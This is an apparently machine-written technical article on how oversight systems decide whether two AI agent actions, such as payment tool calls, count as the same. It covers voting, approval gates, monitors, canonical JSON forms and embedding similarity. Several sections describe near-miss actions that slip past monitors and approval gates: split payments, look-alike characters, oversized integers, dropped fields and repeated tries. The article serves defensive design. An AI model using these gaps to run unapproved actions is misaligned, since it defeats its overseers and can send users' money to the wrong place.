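# How to judge whether two agent actions are the same for oversight purposes

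## What it means for two agent actions to be the same

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on things outside itself, such as files, mailboxes and bank accounts. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on securing agents, describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the model reads the history so far and proposes a next step, a separate program carries out the step, and the result joins the history. An action is one step by which an agent affects or queries its surroundings. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, recorded as a sequence of actions and results.

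Most actions are tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives values for its inputs, which are called arguments. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software, uses this form. In an example from its *Tools* specification (2026), a call names the tool `get_weather` and gives the argument `location` the value "New York". The standard's main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its July version.

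A call's effect also depends on state, which is everything outside the call that determines its result, such as files, balances and address books. The July version has no sessions, so a server that tracks a shopping basket returns an identifier for it, and the model includes that identifier in later calls. The contents of the basket stay on the server. Two identical calls that add an item to the same basket can therefore leave it with different contents, because the basket was empty before one call and not before the other.

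Several ways of overseeing agents require comparing two actions. A developer can sample an agent's next step several times and take the action that most samples propose. A defender can check for instructions planted in a web page or an email by running the agent again without the user's request and treating any tool call that appears in both runs as suspect. When two monitors (models or programs that review an agent's actions and flag some of them) are used on the same run, the operator needs to know whether both flagged the same action. An auditor who replays a recorded run looks for the point where the replay differs from the record. A gateway can check, before a payment goes out, that the call about to run is the one a person approved. Each of these methods needs a matcher, which is any rule or program that takes two actions and returns "same" or "different".

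### One payment and seven variants

Take an agent that pays a company's bills. It proposes this call, and the owner approves it:

`send_payment(payee="northwind", amount=1200, currency="USD", memo="Invoice 4471")`

The table compares seven variants with that base call for three purposes.

| Variant | Same choice, in a vote among samples? | Covered by the owner's approval? | Same money to the same place? |
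|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Arguments in another order, amount written 1200.00 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Memo reworded | Yes | Only if the approval leaves the memo open | Yes |
| (c) Payee "northwind-2" | No | No | Only if both names lead to one account |
| (d) Amount 12000 | No | No | No |
| (e) The identical call, sent a second time | Yes | No, the first call used the approval up | No, 2,400 has gone out |
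| (f) Two calls of 600 | No, the next step is a payment of 600 | No | Yes |
| (g) Identical text, after the address-book entry for northwind has changed | Yes, on the text | Not if the account is a new one | Not if the account is a new one |

The columns differ in ways that can cost money. A matcher that works well for counting votes would let (e) through an approval gate, and the supplier would be paid twice.

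The four arguments of (e) don't show whether a second payment is deliberate or an accidental repeat. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an accidental repeat in which the response to a payment request gets lost and a retry pays again. The paper's remedy is to tie each approval to one execution. Web engineers have long had the same problem, and they solve it by adding an idempotency key to the request. The IETF, which writes internet standards, defines this key in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) as a unique value that the client attaches so that the server can recognize a retry. The client must not reuse the key with different contents, and the server should return the earlier result when it recognizes a retry. Tool makers can also declare that repeating a call is safe. The default assumes that it isn't, and a Model Context Protocol post (2026)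 on these labels warns that an untrusted server can set them falsely.

In (f), no single call looks like the original. US law on reporting cash deals with a similar problem. Under FindLaw's text of *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*, several cash transactions count as one if the institution knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule, considered a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of one money transmitter, on the same day and for the same recipient. Neither agent knew of the other transaction, but the transmitter knew of both, so the rule treats them as one transaction of $14,000. Whether actions count as the same therefore depends partly on how much the person comparing them can see, and a matcher that looks at one call at a time cannot detect (f).

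Variants (c) and (g) depend on the difference between a name and the thing it refers to. The gate in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) lets a call run only after every name that needs a referent has one, and otherwise the agent asks. Even when the referent is correct, its status can change after approval. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an approved invoice payment whose vendor is added to a blocklist before the call runs, so the approval no longer holds even though the call is unchanged.

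Designers disagree about how strictly to define sameness. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) requires exact equality for the action and for security fields that carry meaning, but ignores identifiers that software may regenerate without changing anyone's authority. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, requires new approval when the same content arrives under a new identifier. Either rule can be right, depending on what the identifier stands for.

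A more useful definition starts from the decision that depends on the comparison. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) defines two descriptions of an agent's decision as equivalent when swapping one for the other leaves the user equally well informed and with the same choice to confirm. Differences in wording or secondary detail don't count. The same test applies to actions, where a difference matters if it could change what the overseer ought to do.

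### Richer and coarser representations

One way to build a matcher is to choose what to keep of each action *a*, call that *f(a)*, and count *a* and *b* as the same exactly when *f(a) = f(b)*. If *f* keeps only the tool name, all seven variants match the base call. If *f* keeps the raw text, only (e) and (g) do. A middle option is to keep the payee and amount. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that European payment rules tie a payer's authentication code to this pair. With this option, (c), (d) and each half of (f) fail to match, and the rest match, provided *f* reads 1200.00 as 1200.

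A representation *g* is coarser than *f* if *g* can be computed from *f* alone, so that *g(a) = h(f(a))* for some function *h*. If *f(a) = f(b)*, then *h(f(a)) = h(f(b))*, so *g(a) = g(b)*. Two actions that are the same under *f* are therefore also the same under *g*. Actions that differ under *f* may still be the same under *g*, because *g* can drop the details that distinguish them.

The effects of a call depend on both its text and the state it runs in. Two calls with identical text can therefore have different effects, as in (g), where every byte matches but the money goes to someone else.

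Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, for 1,140 runs in all. Repeated runs agreed more on the sequence of tool names (0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on the arguments (0.69), and fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. Agreement on arguments had no detectable connection with success at the task (a correlation of 0.12). Yagubyan explains that most of the variation is harmless, such as "Alice" versus "alice" in a lookup that ignores case.

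*GraphACM* (2026), which estimates an agent's uncertainty from how far its actions agree, compared matching actions on names and arguments with matching on names alone. It measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Matching on names and arguments averaged 0.811, and matching on names alone averaged 0.794, but the results differed by environment. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, "go to" made up 41–60% of the steps, so a matcher that ignores the destination misses most of what the agent decided. In AppWorld, where agents chose among 173–227 distinct functions, names alone did slightly better. A payment tool is much more like ALFWorld, because every payment has the same action name and all the danger is in the arguments.

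### Similarity and a threshold

The alternative is to score how similar two actions are and call them the same when the score is above a threshold. Many such scores come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts lie close together. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found that these scores track wording far more strongly than meaning. Even a perfect score would leave another difficulty unresolved.

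Equality of representations is transitive (if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*), but closeness is not. Suppose a matcher accepts two payments whenever the larger is at most 1% above the smaller. Starting from 1,200 and raising the amount by 1% eight times gives 1,200 × 1.01⁸, or about 1,299. Each amount matches the one before it, but the last is more than 8% above the first. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gives the example of 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a sugar cube more than the last. A drinker who can't tell any cup from the next can easily tell the first from the last.

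*AgentLens* (2026), which compares runs of coding agents, uses a matcher of this kind. It treats two reads or edits of the same file as equivalent if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. Under that rule, lines 1–100 match lines 51–150, and lines 51–150 match lines 101–200, but lines 1–100 and lines 101–200 don't overlap at all.

Transitivity matters whenever actions are sorted into groups, as in a vote. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) explains that a relation produces disjoint groups only if it is an equivalence relation, which must be transitive. According to *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), programs that link database records generally assume transitivity because it saves comparisons. Applying that assumption to the 1% rule would count 1,200 and 1,299 as votes for the same payment.

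Comparing every action with one fixed reference limits the effect of wrongly treating two different actions as the same. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares each answer with a single anchor, notes that a wrong merge affects that comparison only when the anchor is involved, whereas sorting answers into groups lets one wrong merge change the sizes of several groups. Similarly, if each accepted payment becomes the reference for the next, someone can raise the amount one percent at a time, so each new payment should be compared with the one originally approved.

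### Two errors, and which one is dangerous

A false match occurs when a matcher judges two actions the same although they differ in a way that matters. A false non-match occurs when it judges two actions different although they don't differ in any way that matters. The terms come from biometrics. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains them with a phone that unlocks when a fingerprint scores above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, strangers can unlock the phone, and if it is too high, the owner can't. A reasonable setting might admit a stranger once in 10,000 tries and refuse the owner once in 100,000.

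Both errors occur when a language model does the matching. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of tool calls. Of 1,602 pairs with the same tool and the same arguments, the model labelled 2.3% contradictory. Of 343 pairs with the same tool but different arguments, it labelled 6.1% (about 21) equivalent. Some of those differences may have been harmless, so 6.1% is an upper limit on the rate of false matches in that group.

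An audit of 200 merged pairs in *Anchor and Check* found 8% clearly wrong. Such a figure is the share of declared matches that were wrong, and it depends on how many truly different pairs were compared.

Whether a false match or a false non-match is worse depends on what happens after a match. The impostor NIST describes may want to pass for the phone's owner, which takes a false match, or may want to avoid being recognized and setting off an alarm, which takes a false non-match. Checks on agents fall into the same two groups.

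| Check | What follows from a match | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among sampled actions | The action gains support | False match |
| Second run without the user's request | The call comes under suspicion | False non-match |
| Two monitors, with a halt if both flag the same action | The agent halts | False non-match |
| Replay of a recorded run | The auditor accepts the record | False match |
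| Approved call against the call about to run | The call runs | False match |

A near-miss action is designed to fall just on the wrong side of a matcher's boundary, and the table shows which side its designer will aim for. Because that side depends on the row, anyone who moves a matcher from one row to another has to reset it. A loose matcher suits the second run, where the drawback is some false alarms, but at the approval gate it lets (c) through.

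### Combining two matchers

Requiring two matchers to both return "same" can only lower the rate of false matches and raise the rate of false non-matches, compared with using one. Accepting a "same" from either matcher does the opposite. If each matcher has a 2% false match rate and a 5% false non-match rate, and their errors are independent, requiring both gives 0.04% false matches and 9.75% false non-matches, while accepting either gives 3.96% and 0.25%. An approval gate should therefore require both matchers to return "same", and an alarm should go off if either does.

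*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses the permissive combination to score agents. Calls whose arguments match exactly count as the same, and a language model judges only calls with the same name and different arguments. This saves money and allows harmless variation, but the exact test can never overrule the model when it wrongly accepts a call.

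The weakest part of the arithmetic is its assumption that errors are independent. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested a language model and a rule-based program on whether each of 2,194 pairs of shop listings described the same product. Only the model was wrong on 67 pairs, only the program on 64, and both on 41. If their errors were independent, their totals of 108 and 105 would produce about 5 shared errors. Neither way of combining the two verdicts corrects the 41 shared errors, and an adversary would look for such cases.

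### When an adversary picks the case

Error rates are averages over a set of pairs, and the set rarely includes deliberate attempts to cause an error. In biometrics this is part of the definition. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* entry refers to "zero-effort" impostors, people who make no attempt to resemble their target. Yagubyan's finding that variation in arguments is harmless has the same limit, since it describes agents doing ordinary tasks.

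An agent can get a false match just by trying repeatedly, even without a strategy. With a 1% false match rate, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance falls to about 1%. Limiting the number of tries is therefore as useful as improving the matcher, and takes less effort.

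Real tries aren't independent, and a deterministic matcher returns the same verdict on the same pair every time. An adversary who learns where the errors cluster needs fewer tries. In the GPT-4.1 test, none of the 695 pairs with different tools were judged equivalent, so all of the roughly 21 candidate false matches had the same tool and different arguments. The rate of candidate false matches is 2% over all 1,038 differing pairs, which would take about 34 independent tries for an even chance of success. Among the same-tool pairs, which an adversary would choose, the rate is 6.1%, and about 11 such tries are enough. Variants (c) and (d) are both same-tool pairs. An evaluation meant to support an approval gate should separately report the error rate on same-tool pairs built to be confused.

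## Exact matching of tool names and arguments

An exact matcher treats two actions as the same when chosen parts of them are equal. It uses no score or threshold, always gives the same result for the same pair, and can be checked by hand. Its errors come from the choice of which parts to compare and how to interpret them.

### Name only, selected arguments, all arguments

The loosest level compares only tool names. This is enough to count how often an agent sends payments, or to notice that it has started sending them. But it doesn't distinguish one payment from another, and how much this hurts a vote depends on the tools, as the GraphACM results showed.

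A stricter matcher also compares selected arguments, such as the payee and amount of a payment. *AIRGuard* (2026), which checks agents' actions against a policy, reduces every call to four fields: a capability from a fixed vocabulary, the target, the expected effect, and the resource that led the agent to propose the action. Payment tools with different names then count as one capability. The last field, which isn't in the call itself, distinguishes a payment prompted by an invoice in the user's files from an identical payment prompted by a web page.

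An approval gate should list the arguments to ignore rather than the arguments to compare, because tools change. Suppose `send_payment` gains an optional argument that charges the fee to another account. If the matcher compares only listed arguments, it will ignore the new one until somebody updates the list, and an unapproved call can go through. With a list of arguments to ignore, the matcher will compare the new one from the first day. If somebody forgets to add a harmless argument to that list, the owner gets a needless question.

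Apart from comparing raw text, the strictest test requires the tool name and every argument to match. A single verdict may not show where two calls differ. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025), which tests small language models on function calling, scores function names, argument names and argument values separately. The value score covers only arguments whose names the model got right. A call that omits `amount` can therefore score perfectly on values and lose points only on argument names, so an overseer who logs these scores needs all three.

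### How a benchmark checks a call

Much of the practical experience with matching whole calls comes from benchmarks for function calling, another name for tool calling. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which presents the best known of these benchmarks, describes a method that compares abstract syntax trees and scales to thousands of functions. An abstract syntax tree is a parser's representation of the structure of a piece of code. For a call, it includes the function's name and arguments but not the spacing or the style of quotation marks.

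Llama Stack's *feat* commit, which ports the leaderboard's code to Meta's open-source toolkit, shows how the code parses calls written in Python. It deletes line breaks, adds missing square brackets, and passes the text to Python's own parser. Text that doesn't parse fails. If the text parses, the code builds a dictionary of argument names and values.

Parsing already determines whether some calls count as the same. The parser works out arithmetic, so `amount=600*2` becomes 1200. It turns a bare word into a string, so `payee=northwind` and `payee="northwind"` give the same result. It also drops most arguments passed without a name, so it keeps only the amount from `send_payment("northwind", amount=1200)`. This is acceptable in a benchmark, because the checker then finds `payee` missing and fails the call. The same parser would be dangerous at an approval gate, because payments of the same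 amount to "northwind" and "northwind-2" would produce identical dictionaries if the payee were passed without its argument name.

After parsing, the checker compares the call with a reference answer, which lists one or more accepted values for each argument. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), the checker uses the syntax tree to decide whether the functions, their parameters and the parameters' types are correct. For tasks with several turns, the checker compares both the state (a virtual file system, for example) and the model's response with a reference after each turn, and the model passes only if both are right every time.

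### Correct calls marked wrong

A list of accepted values has to anticipate every correct way of writing an argument. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) describes a task that asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" and accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL" as the location. When the request was changed to say "Miami,FL", models answered "Miami, FL" and failed. The list rejects this correct answer but accepts "FL", which names a whole state.

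They rephrased 200 requests in this way and tested nine models chosen from the top of the January 2025 leaderboard. Scores fell by 8% to 19%. Mismatched argument values made up 70–90% of the errors, and they attribute most of the failures to the evaluation. Some of those mismatches may have been real mistakes, but a manual check of 50 rephrasings found none that changed the meaning, which makes their explanation more plausible.

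Argument matching does better on the leaderboard's original wording. In *Switchcraft*, Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) scored GPT-5.3-chat's calls with both the leaderboard's checker and a more tolerant one of their own. On 2,351 of the leaderboard's single-turn tasks, its checker rejected 67 calls (2.9%) that the tolerant one accepted, and accepted 6 that the tolerant one rejected. The gap was much larger on other datasets. On ConFETTI, which contains 506 turns from human-written conversations, the leaderboard's checker passed none of the model's answers, while the tolerant checker passed 53%.

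Much of that gap comes from a software fault rather than strictness. The leaderboard's checker doesn't recognize nested objects, a common data type, and aborts on them, so it rejected arguments that were byte-for-byte identical to the reference. Other rejections show the limits of exact matching. In one, the model gave the same two search keywords in the opposite order. In another, it left out a page number whose documented default was the expected value, 0.

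Tolerant matching also makes errors, so the 67 calls are only an estimate of the leaderboard's mistakes. The checker built by Agarwal and colleagues ignores the order of simple lists. That suits search keywords, but it would also equate a latitude and longitude with the same two numbers swapped. The checker also treats a timestamp ending in Z, which means universal time, as equal to the same timestamp without the Z. This is harmless for a birth date, but for a payment scheduled in New York, where a time without a zone normally means local time, it could equate two times that are four or five hours apart. For longer strings, the checker falls back on embedding similarity.

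Exact matching can misjudge a call when the reference answer is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of ConFETTI's 506 reference answers. In one, a user asked for the balance of a savings account but the reference answer gave the checking account's number, so an exact matcher would have accepted the wrong call and rejected the right one.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger error figure for the leaderboard. Three experts reviewed 200 verdicts from its fourth version and disagreed with 40, or 20%. The failures the paper traces in detail came from tasks with several turns, where the checker compares states, so the 20% is not an error rate for argument matching. It also doesn't separate calls wrongly failed from calls wrongly passed.

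### Building a canonical form

A benchmark can include a list of accepted values because its tasks are known in advance. An overseer comparing two live calls has no such list, so the usual substitute is a canonical form, a single standard way of writing all actions that are meant to count as the same. Two actions match when their canonical forms are equal.

Take variant (a) of the payment example, which has its arguments in another order and the amount written 1200.00:

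`send_payment(memo="Invoice 4471", currency="USD", payee="northwind", amount=1200.00)`

A program can put it into canonical form in seven steps.

1. Parse the text into a tool name and a set of named arguments, and reject anything ambiguous.
2. Sort the argument names (the keys): amount, currency, memo, payee.
3. Normalize numbers, so that 1200.00 becomes 1200.
4. Insert defaults. If the tool assumes US dollars, a call without a currency gains `"currency":"USD"`, and the program sorts the keys again.
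5. Resolve aliases and paths, so that two names for one tool, or two routes to one file, become one.
6. Serialize, which means writing the result as a single string.
7. Compute the digest, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes.

After the sixth step, (a) and the original call have both become this string:

`{"arguments":{"amount":1200,"currency":"USD","memo":"Invoice 4471","payee":"northwind"},"tool":"send_payment"}`

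The digest makes the comparison quick but doesn't remove trivial differences between the texts. Changing even one byte produces a completely different digest, so the digests can't show whether the texts differ by a stray comma or name different payees. A system that stores digests should also keep the canonical text so that a person can find the difference.

Each step before the digest treats some difference as irrelevant. Sorting arguments by name is safe because the tool identifies each value by its name. Inserting a default is safe only if the tool uses that default. Agarwal and colleagues read defaults from the tool's description, which is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but a description can be out of date. Suppose the description lists US dollars as the default, but the tool now uses euros. The program will then match a call that specifies "USD" with one that omits the currency,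 and the two will pay different sums. Sending the tool the call with the default filled in prevents this error.

Aliases vary in how much they depend on outside facts. A fixed table can equate "Illinois" with "IL". But to decide whether `reports/../q3.txt` and `q3.txt` are the same file, a program has to know the current folder and whether `reports` is a link to somewhere else, so the canonical form depends on the system's state as well as on the call.

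*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends putting JSON, the text format that most tool calls use, into a stable form with a fixed key order before hashing, so that different clients compute the same hash for the same intent. Fixing the key order isn't enough, because two clients may still write the same amount differently or disagree about whether to include a default value. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for authorizing transactions, also requires rules for representing decimals, currencies, timestamps and Unicode text, and for handling null, JSON's marker for an empty value. Null needs its own rule because leaving out a field and setting it to null can mean different things. In a tool that edits records, leaving out the memo field may keep the old memo, while setting it to null may erase it.

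### What RFC 8785 fixes and what it leaves alone

For the serializing step, many systems can use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define in *RFC 8785*. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard. JCS's rules draw heavily on the way JavaScript writes JSON.

| Difference between two JSON texts | Result under JCS |
|---|---|
| Spaces and line breaks between elements | JCS removes them |
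| Order of keys | JCS sorts them, including keys inside nested objects |
| 4.50, 2e-3 and 1E30 | JCS writes 4.5, 0.002 and 1e+30 |
| The euro sign, written directly or as an escape code | JCS writes the sign itself |
| The same key twice in one object | JCS forbids it |
| Order of items in a list | Stays different |
| A default written out in one text and missing from the other | Stays different |
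| The strings "1200" and "1200.00" | Stay different |
| The letter é as one character, or as e plus a combining accent | Stays different |

Two programs produce the same bytes only if they agree on details as small as how to sort keys. JCS sorts them by their UTF-16 codes, which JavaScript and Java use internally for characters. A program that sorts by UTF-8 instead can put an emoji and a Hebrew letter in the opposite order and so get a different digest. Rundgren and colleagues note that this seldom matters, because argument names are nearly always plain ASCII.

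The row about strings matters more for payments. The RFC advises developers to put values that don't suit JSON's number type into strings, and it gives money as an example because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds decimal fractions. But JCS doesn't normalize numbers inside strings. If the payment tool follows this advice, JCS leaves the original call with "1200" and variant (a) with "1200.00", so the two no longer match. The application has to normalize the amount before applying JCS, for example by always writing two decimal places or by counting in whole cents. The goal is the result given in *Same Data, Different Bytes* (2026), where changing 34 to 34.0 preserves the identifier but changing it to 43 doesn't.

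JCS also leaves Unicode text unchanged. A payee called "Café Nord" can therefore have two digests, depending on how the é is encoded, although both versions look identical on screen. Unicode Normalization Form C (NFC) converts such variants to a single form, and *Same Data, Different Bytes* describes it as a complement to JCS. Normalization has to come before the check for repeated keys because it can make two different keys identical. But Linux normally treats file names that differ only in this way as separate files, so a matcher that applies NFC to paths can mistake one file for another.

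### Integers above 2^53

JCS can also merge two different calls because it handles numbers as JavaScript does, in double precision, a format with 53 significant binary digits. This format can hold every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9007199254740992, but only the even ones from there to 2^54. The number 9007199254740993 is halfway between two of those even numbers, and under the rounding rule it becomes 9007199254740992, so two calls that differ only in these numbers are treated as the same.

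Suppose a bank uses 16-digit account numbers and the owner approves a payment to account 9007199254740992. The agent then sends a call with 9007199254740993. A matcher that reads JSON numbers in double precision gets 9007199254740992 both times, so it writes the same canonical form and computes the same digest for both calls. If the payment service runs on Python, which reads whole numbers exactly, the money goes to the account ending in 3. A stronger hash function would not prevent this false match, because the two calls became identical before the matcher computed the digest.

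Rundgren and colleagues require every number to fit double precision. They recommend keeping integers between −9007199254740991 and 9007199254740991 and using strings for longer ones. The upper limit is 2^53 − 1 because the next two integers, 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, become the same number when converted to double precision. A matcher should therefore check the range on the original text, before conversion, and reject any integer outside it. Account numbers and other identifiers should be strings whatever their length, since nobody does arithmetic with them.

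### Faramesh and the differences it drops

Some systems build a canonical form that goes well beyond JCS. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer between an agent and its tools. The layer converts each proposed action into a "canonical action representation", computes a digest, and applies a policy that permits, denies or defers the action. Fatmi works at Faramesh Labs, which makes the system, and so has an interest in the result of the evaluation.

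The paper includes a worked trace with three versions of an email. The first has the subject "hi" and the body "ok". The second has the same contents with the keys in a different order. The third adds a space after "ok" and a field called `meta` that contains only a null value. All three end up with the same canonical text and digest, whereas JCS would match only the first two.

Dropping the space and the extra field is almost certainly safe in a short email. But a trailing space in a password is part of the password, and in the text format Markdown two trailing spaces make a line break. Whether the field can be dropped depends on what the email tool does with it. A tool that ignores unknown fields will behave the same with or without `meta`. If the dropped field were one the tool understands, such as a list of hidden recipients, the system would give the same digest to a private message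 and to one that also goes to strangers. Fatmi puts semantic interpretation outside the system's scope, but deciding that a field can be dropped is a judgment about meaning, and someone has to make it for each tool.

Running the canonical form and discarding the original text makes dropped differences harmless without inspecting each of them. The extra space and the `meta` field then never reach the email tool. Three messages with the same canonical form produce the same request, so the verdict "same" is guaranteed to be correct as long as the state is also the same. If the gate checks the canonical form but forwards the original, every dropped detail reaches the tool unchecked. In Fatmi's trace, the component that carries out actions accepts only a signed permit tied to the digest, which protects the user only if that component also sends the canonical message.

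For signatures, Rundgren and colleagues say the main advantage of canonicalization is that data can be sent in its original form, with the canonical version used only for computing. That is reasonable for JCS, which mostly removes differences that any correct JSON parser would remove too. The argument gets weaker as a canonical form drops more information. A system can also run the canonical form itself, because JCS output is valid JSON, and the RFC mentions sending it as an option.

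Running the canonical form can change what the agent meant to do. If the program strips a space that mattered, the tool will write a damaged file or fail to log in. Such a fault will probably be noticed, and the user's approval still covers exactly what ran. The matcher should still refuse numbers that it can't represent, because in the bank example, running the canonical form would send the money to the approved account ending in 2 when the agent had asked for the one ending in 3.

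Fatmi reports that a determinism test produced one digest from 10,000 inputs. This shows that the program is consistent, but not that it treats the right actions as the same, because a matcher that keeps only the tool name would also give one digest for 10,000 different payments. To show correct equivalence, a test must include pairs of actions that differ in one way that matters, such as the payee or a digit of the amount, and the two digests in each pair must differ. If none of 10,000 independent pairs of this kind shared a digest, the false match rate for similar pairs would be below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

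In another, more relevant test, he presented permits issued for one action together with a new action 10,000 times, and every attempt failed. But a message like the last one in the trace has the same digest as the plain version, so it would pass with that version's permit. The test can't reveal errors in what the canonical form drops.

Faramesh also uses the digest to block repeats. In a test with a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. Blocking variant (e), the identical payment sent again, is what the owner wants if the repeat is an accident. But if the supplier is due the same amount every month and the memo never changes, a deliberate second payment has the same digest, and a system that relies on the digest alone will treat it as already settled. *Provable Authority* adds a nonce, a value meant for one use, to the data it hashes, so that two deliberate payments have different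 digests. A retry has to reuse the original nonce, as it would an idempotency key.

### The payment example at each level

| Variant | Tool name | Name, payee and amount | Canonical form of all arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Other order, 1200.00 | Same | Same | Same |
| (b) Memo reworded | Same | Same | Different |
| (c) Payee "northwind-2" | Same | Different | Different |
| (d) Amount 12000 | Same | Different | Different |
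| (e) Identical call again | Same | Same | Same |
| (f) Two calls of 600, each compared with the original | Same | Different | Different |
| (g) Identical text, address book changed | Same | Same | Same |

Comparing canonical forms gives the right result for (a), which comparing raw text would get wrong. Matching on the tool name alone treats (c) and (d) as the same action as the approved payment, so it can't be used for an approval gate.

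The middle and last columns give different results for (b). "Different" is a false non-match if the owner's approval allows any memo, but "same" is a false match if the supplier uses the memo to decide which invoice to close. Rules for writing JSON can't determine whether such a difference matters, so the designer has to decide this for each argument.

No level can detect (f), because each compares one call at a time. A canonical form for a group of payments could detect it by summing the amounts per payee, but only once the group was complete, when the money would already have been sent.

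Variants (e) and (g) match at every level because nothing in the call has changed. A nonce or an idempotency key handles (e). For (g), the alias step could replace "northwind" with the account number from the address book each time. The two forms would then differ because the program would read the state as well as the text.

### Near-miss actions and their remedies

An exact matcher is deterministic, so an adversary gains nothing by repeating a rejected call. The adversary has to find a difference that the matcher ignores by design, which will then work every time until somebody fixes the rule. These differences fall into three classes.

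An agent can freely change any field the matcher ignores. An approval gate should reject fields that the tool's definition doesn't contain and run the canonical form of the call, so that nothing unchecked reaches the tool. Where a match raises an alarm, an agent can avoid the match by changing any compared field that doesn't affect the outcome, most easily a free-text memo. A matcher for alarms should therefore compare only the arguments that determine the effect, such as payee and amount, and accept a few false alarms.

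**Look-alike characters.** The Cyrillic letter о looks like the Latin o but has a different code. An exact matcher correctly treats payee names that differ only in this letter as different strings, even after NFC normalization, but the person approving the payment is likely to be deceived. A look-alike letter can also get a blocked payee past the blocklist if a later program converts the letter to its Latin counterpart or looks for the closest name. Identifiers should use a small permitted alphabet, and the approval screen should show the account that the name leads to. In free text, where people legitimately use many scripts, the screen can at least mark words that mix them.

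**The matcher and the tool may parse the same call differently.** They may read a large integer as different values, or one may keep the first value of a repeated key while the other keeps the last. This can cause a false match, because the matcher compares a value that the tool won't use. False mismatches also happen, even without an adversary. Rundgren and colleagues show one JSON text that gives two canonical strings, because one parser keeps "055" as a string and another converts it to a number and writes it back as "55". They require parsers to leave such strings untouched and to convert them only afterwards.

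The general remedy for parser disagreement is for the gate to read the original text under strict rules, reject repeated keys and out-of-range numbers, and pass only its own canonical output to the tool. The tool still has to parse that output, but the ambiguous constructions are gone. Llama Stack does part of this for calls written in Java and JavaScript, where its parser raises an error if an argument name appears twice. Rejecting the call is better than choosing one of the two values, because the parser cannot determine which one the tool would have used.

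## Embedding similarity

With exact matching, a designer can either reject a reworded memo or leave the memo out of the comparison and accept any text there. Embedding similarity is a middle option that scores how close the new text is to the old.

### From a call to a score

A program first writes the call as text, either in its raw form or as a sentence describing it. An embedding model then computes the text's embedding, often about a thousand numbers long. To compare two calls with embeddings *u* and *v*, the matcher computes the cosine of the angle between them:

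cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The matcher returns "same" if the cosine reaches a threshold.

Designers set the similarity threshold at very different levels. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter*, which drops near-duplicate documents, uses 0.95 by default. Scott Frias's *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* examines the code at 11 places where a keyword search suggested a similarity check. Nine were real checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

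The same cosine similarity can also mean different things in different models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined sentence pairs that people had rated as almost unrelated. Most models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave them 0.6 to 1. With an E5 model, a threshold of 0.6 would accept all of them. Anyone who changes the embedding model therefore has to set the threshold again.

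### Why designers use it

Embedding similarity is fast, and on some tasks it is nearly as accurate as the alternatives. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, which requires deciding whether a description of an agent's action matches a milestone in the task. On 500 such pairs, embedding similarity was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds, while a language model judge was right 85.39% of the time and took about 780 seconds. The 81.3% may be slightly too high because it comes from the threshold that worked best on those same pairs.

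Embeddings save more computation over a language model as the number of comparisons grows. To check a new action against a thousand earlier ones, a system with stored embeddings runs the embedding model once and does a thousand quick multiplications, while a language model would have to process all thousand pairs. Speed matters most for checks that run at every step, such as *MELON* (2025), which looks for planted instructions by comparing tool calls from two runs.

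### Skipping an agent's repeated actions

*Reducing Redundant Actions in ReAct Agents via Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses embeddings to stop agents from repeating actions. ReAct agents alternate between written reasoning and actions, and often send several search queries that mean the same thing. When a new action is too similar to an earlier one, the filter skips it and adds a note to the model's context.

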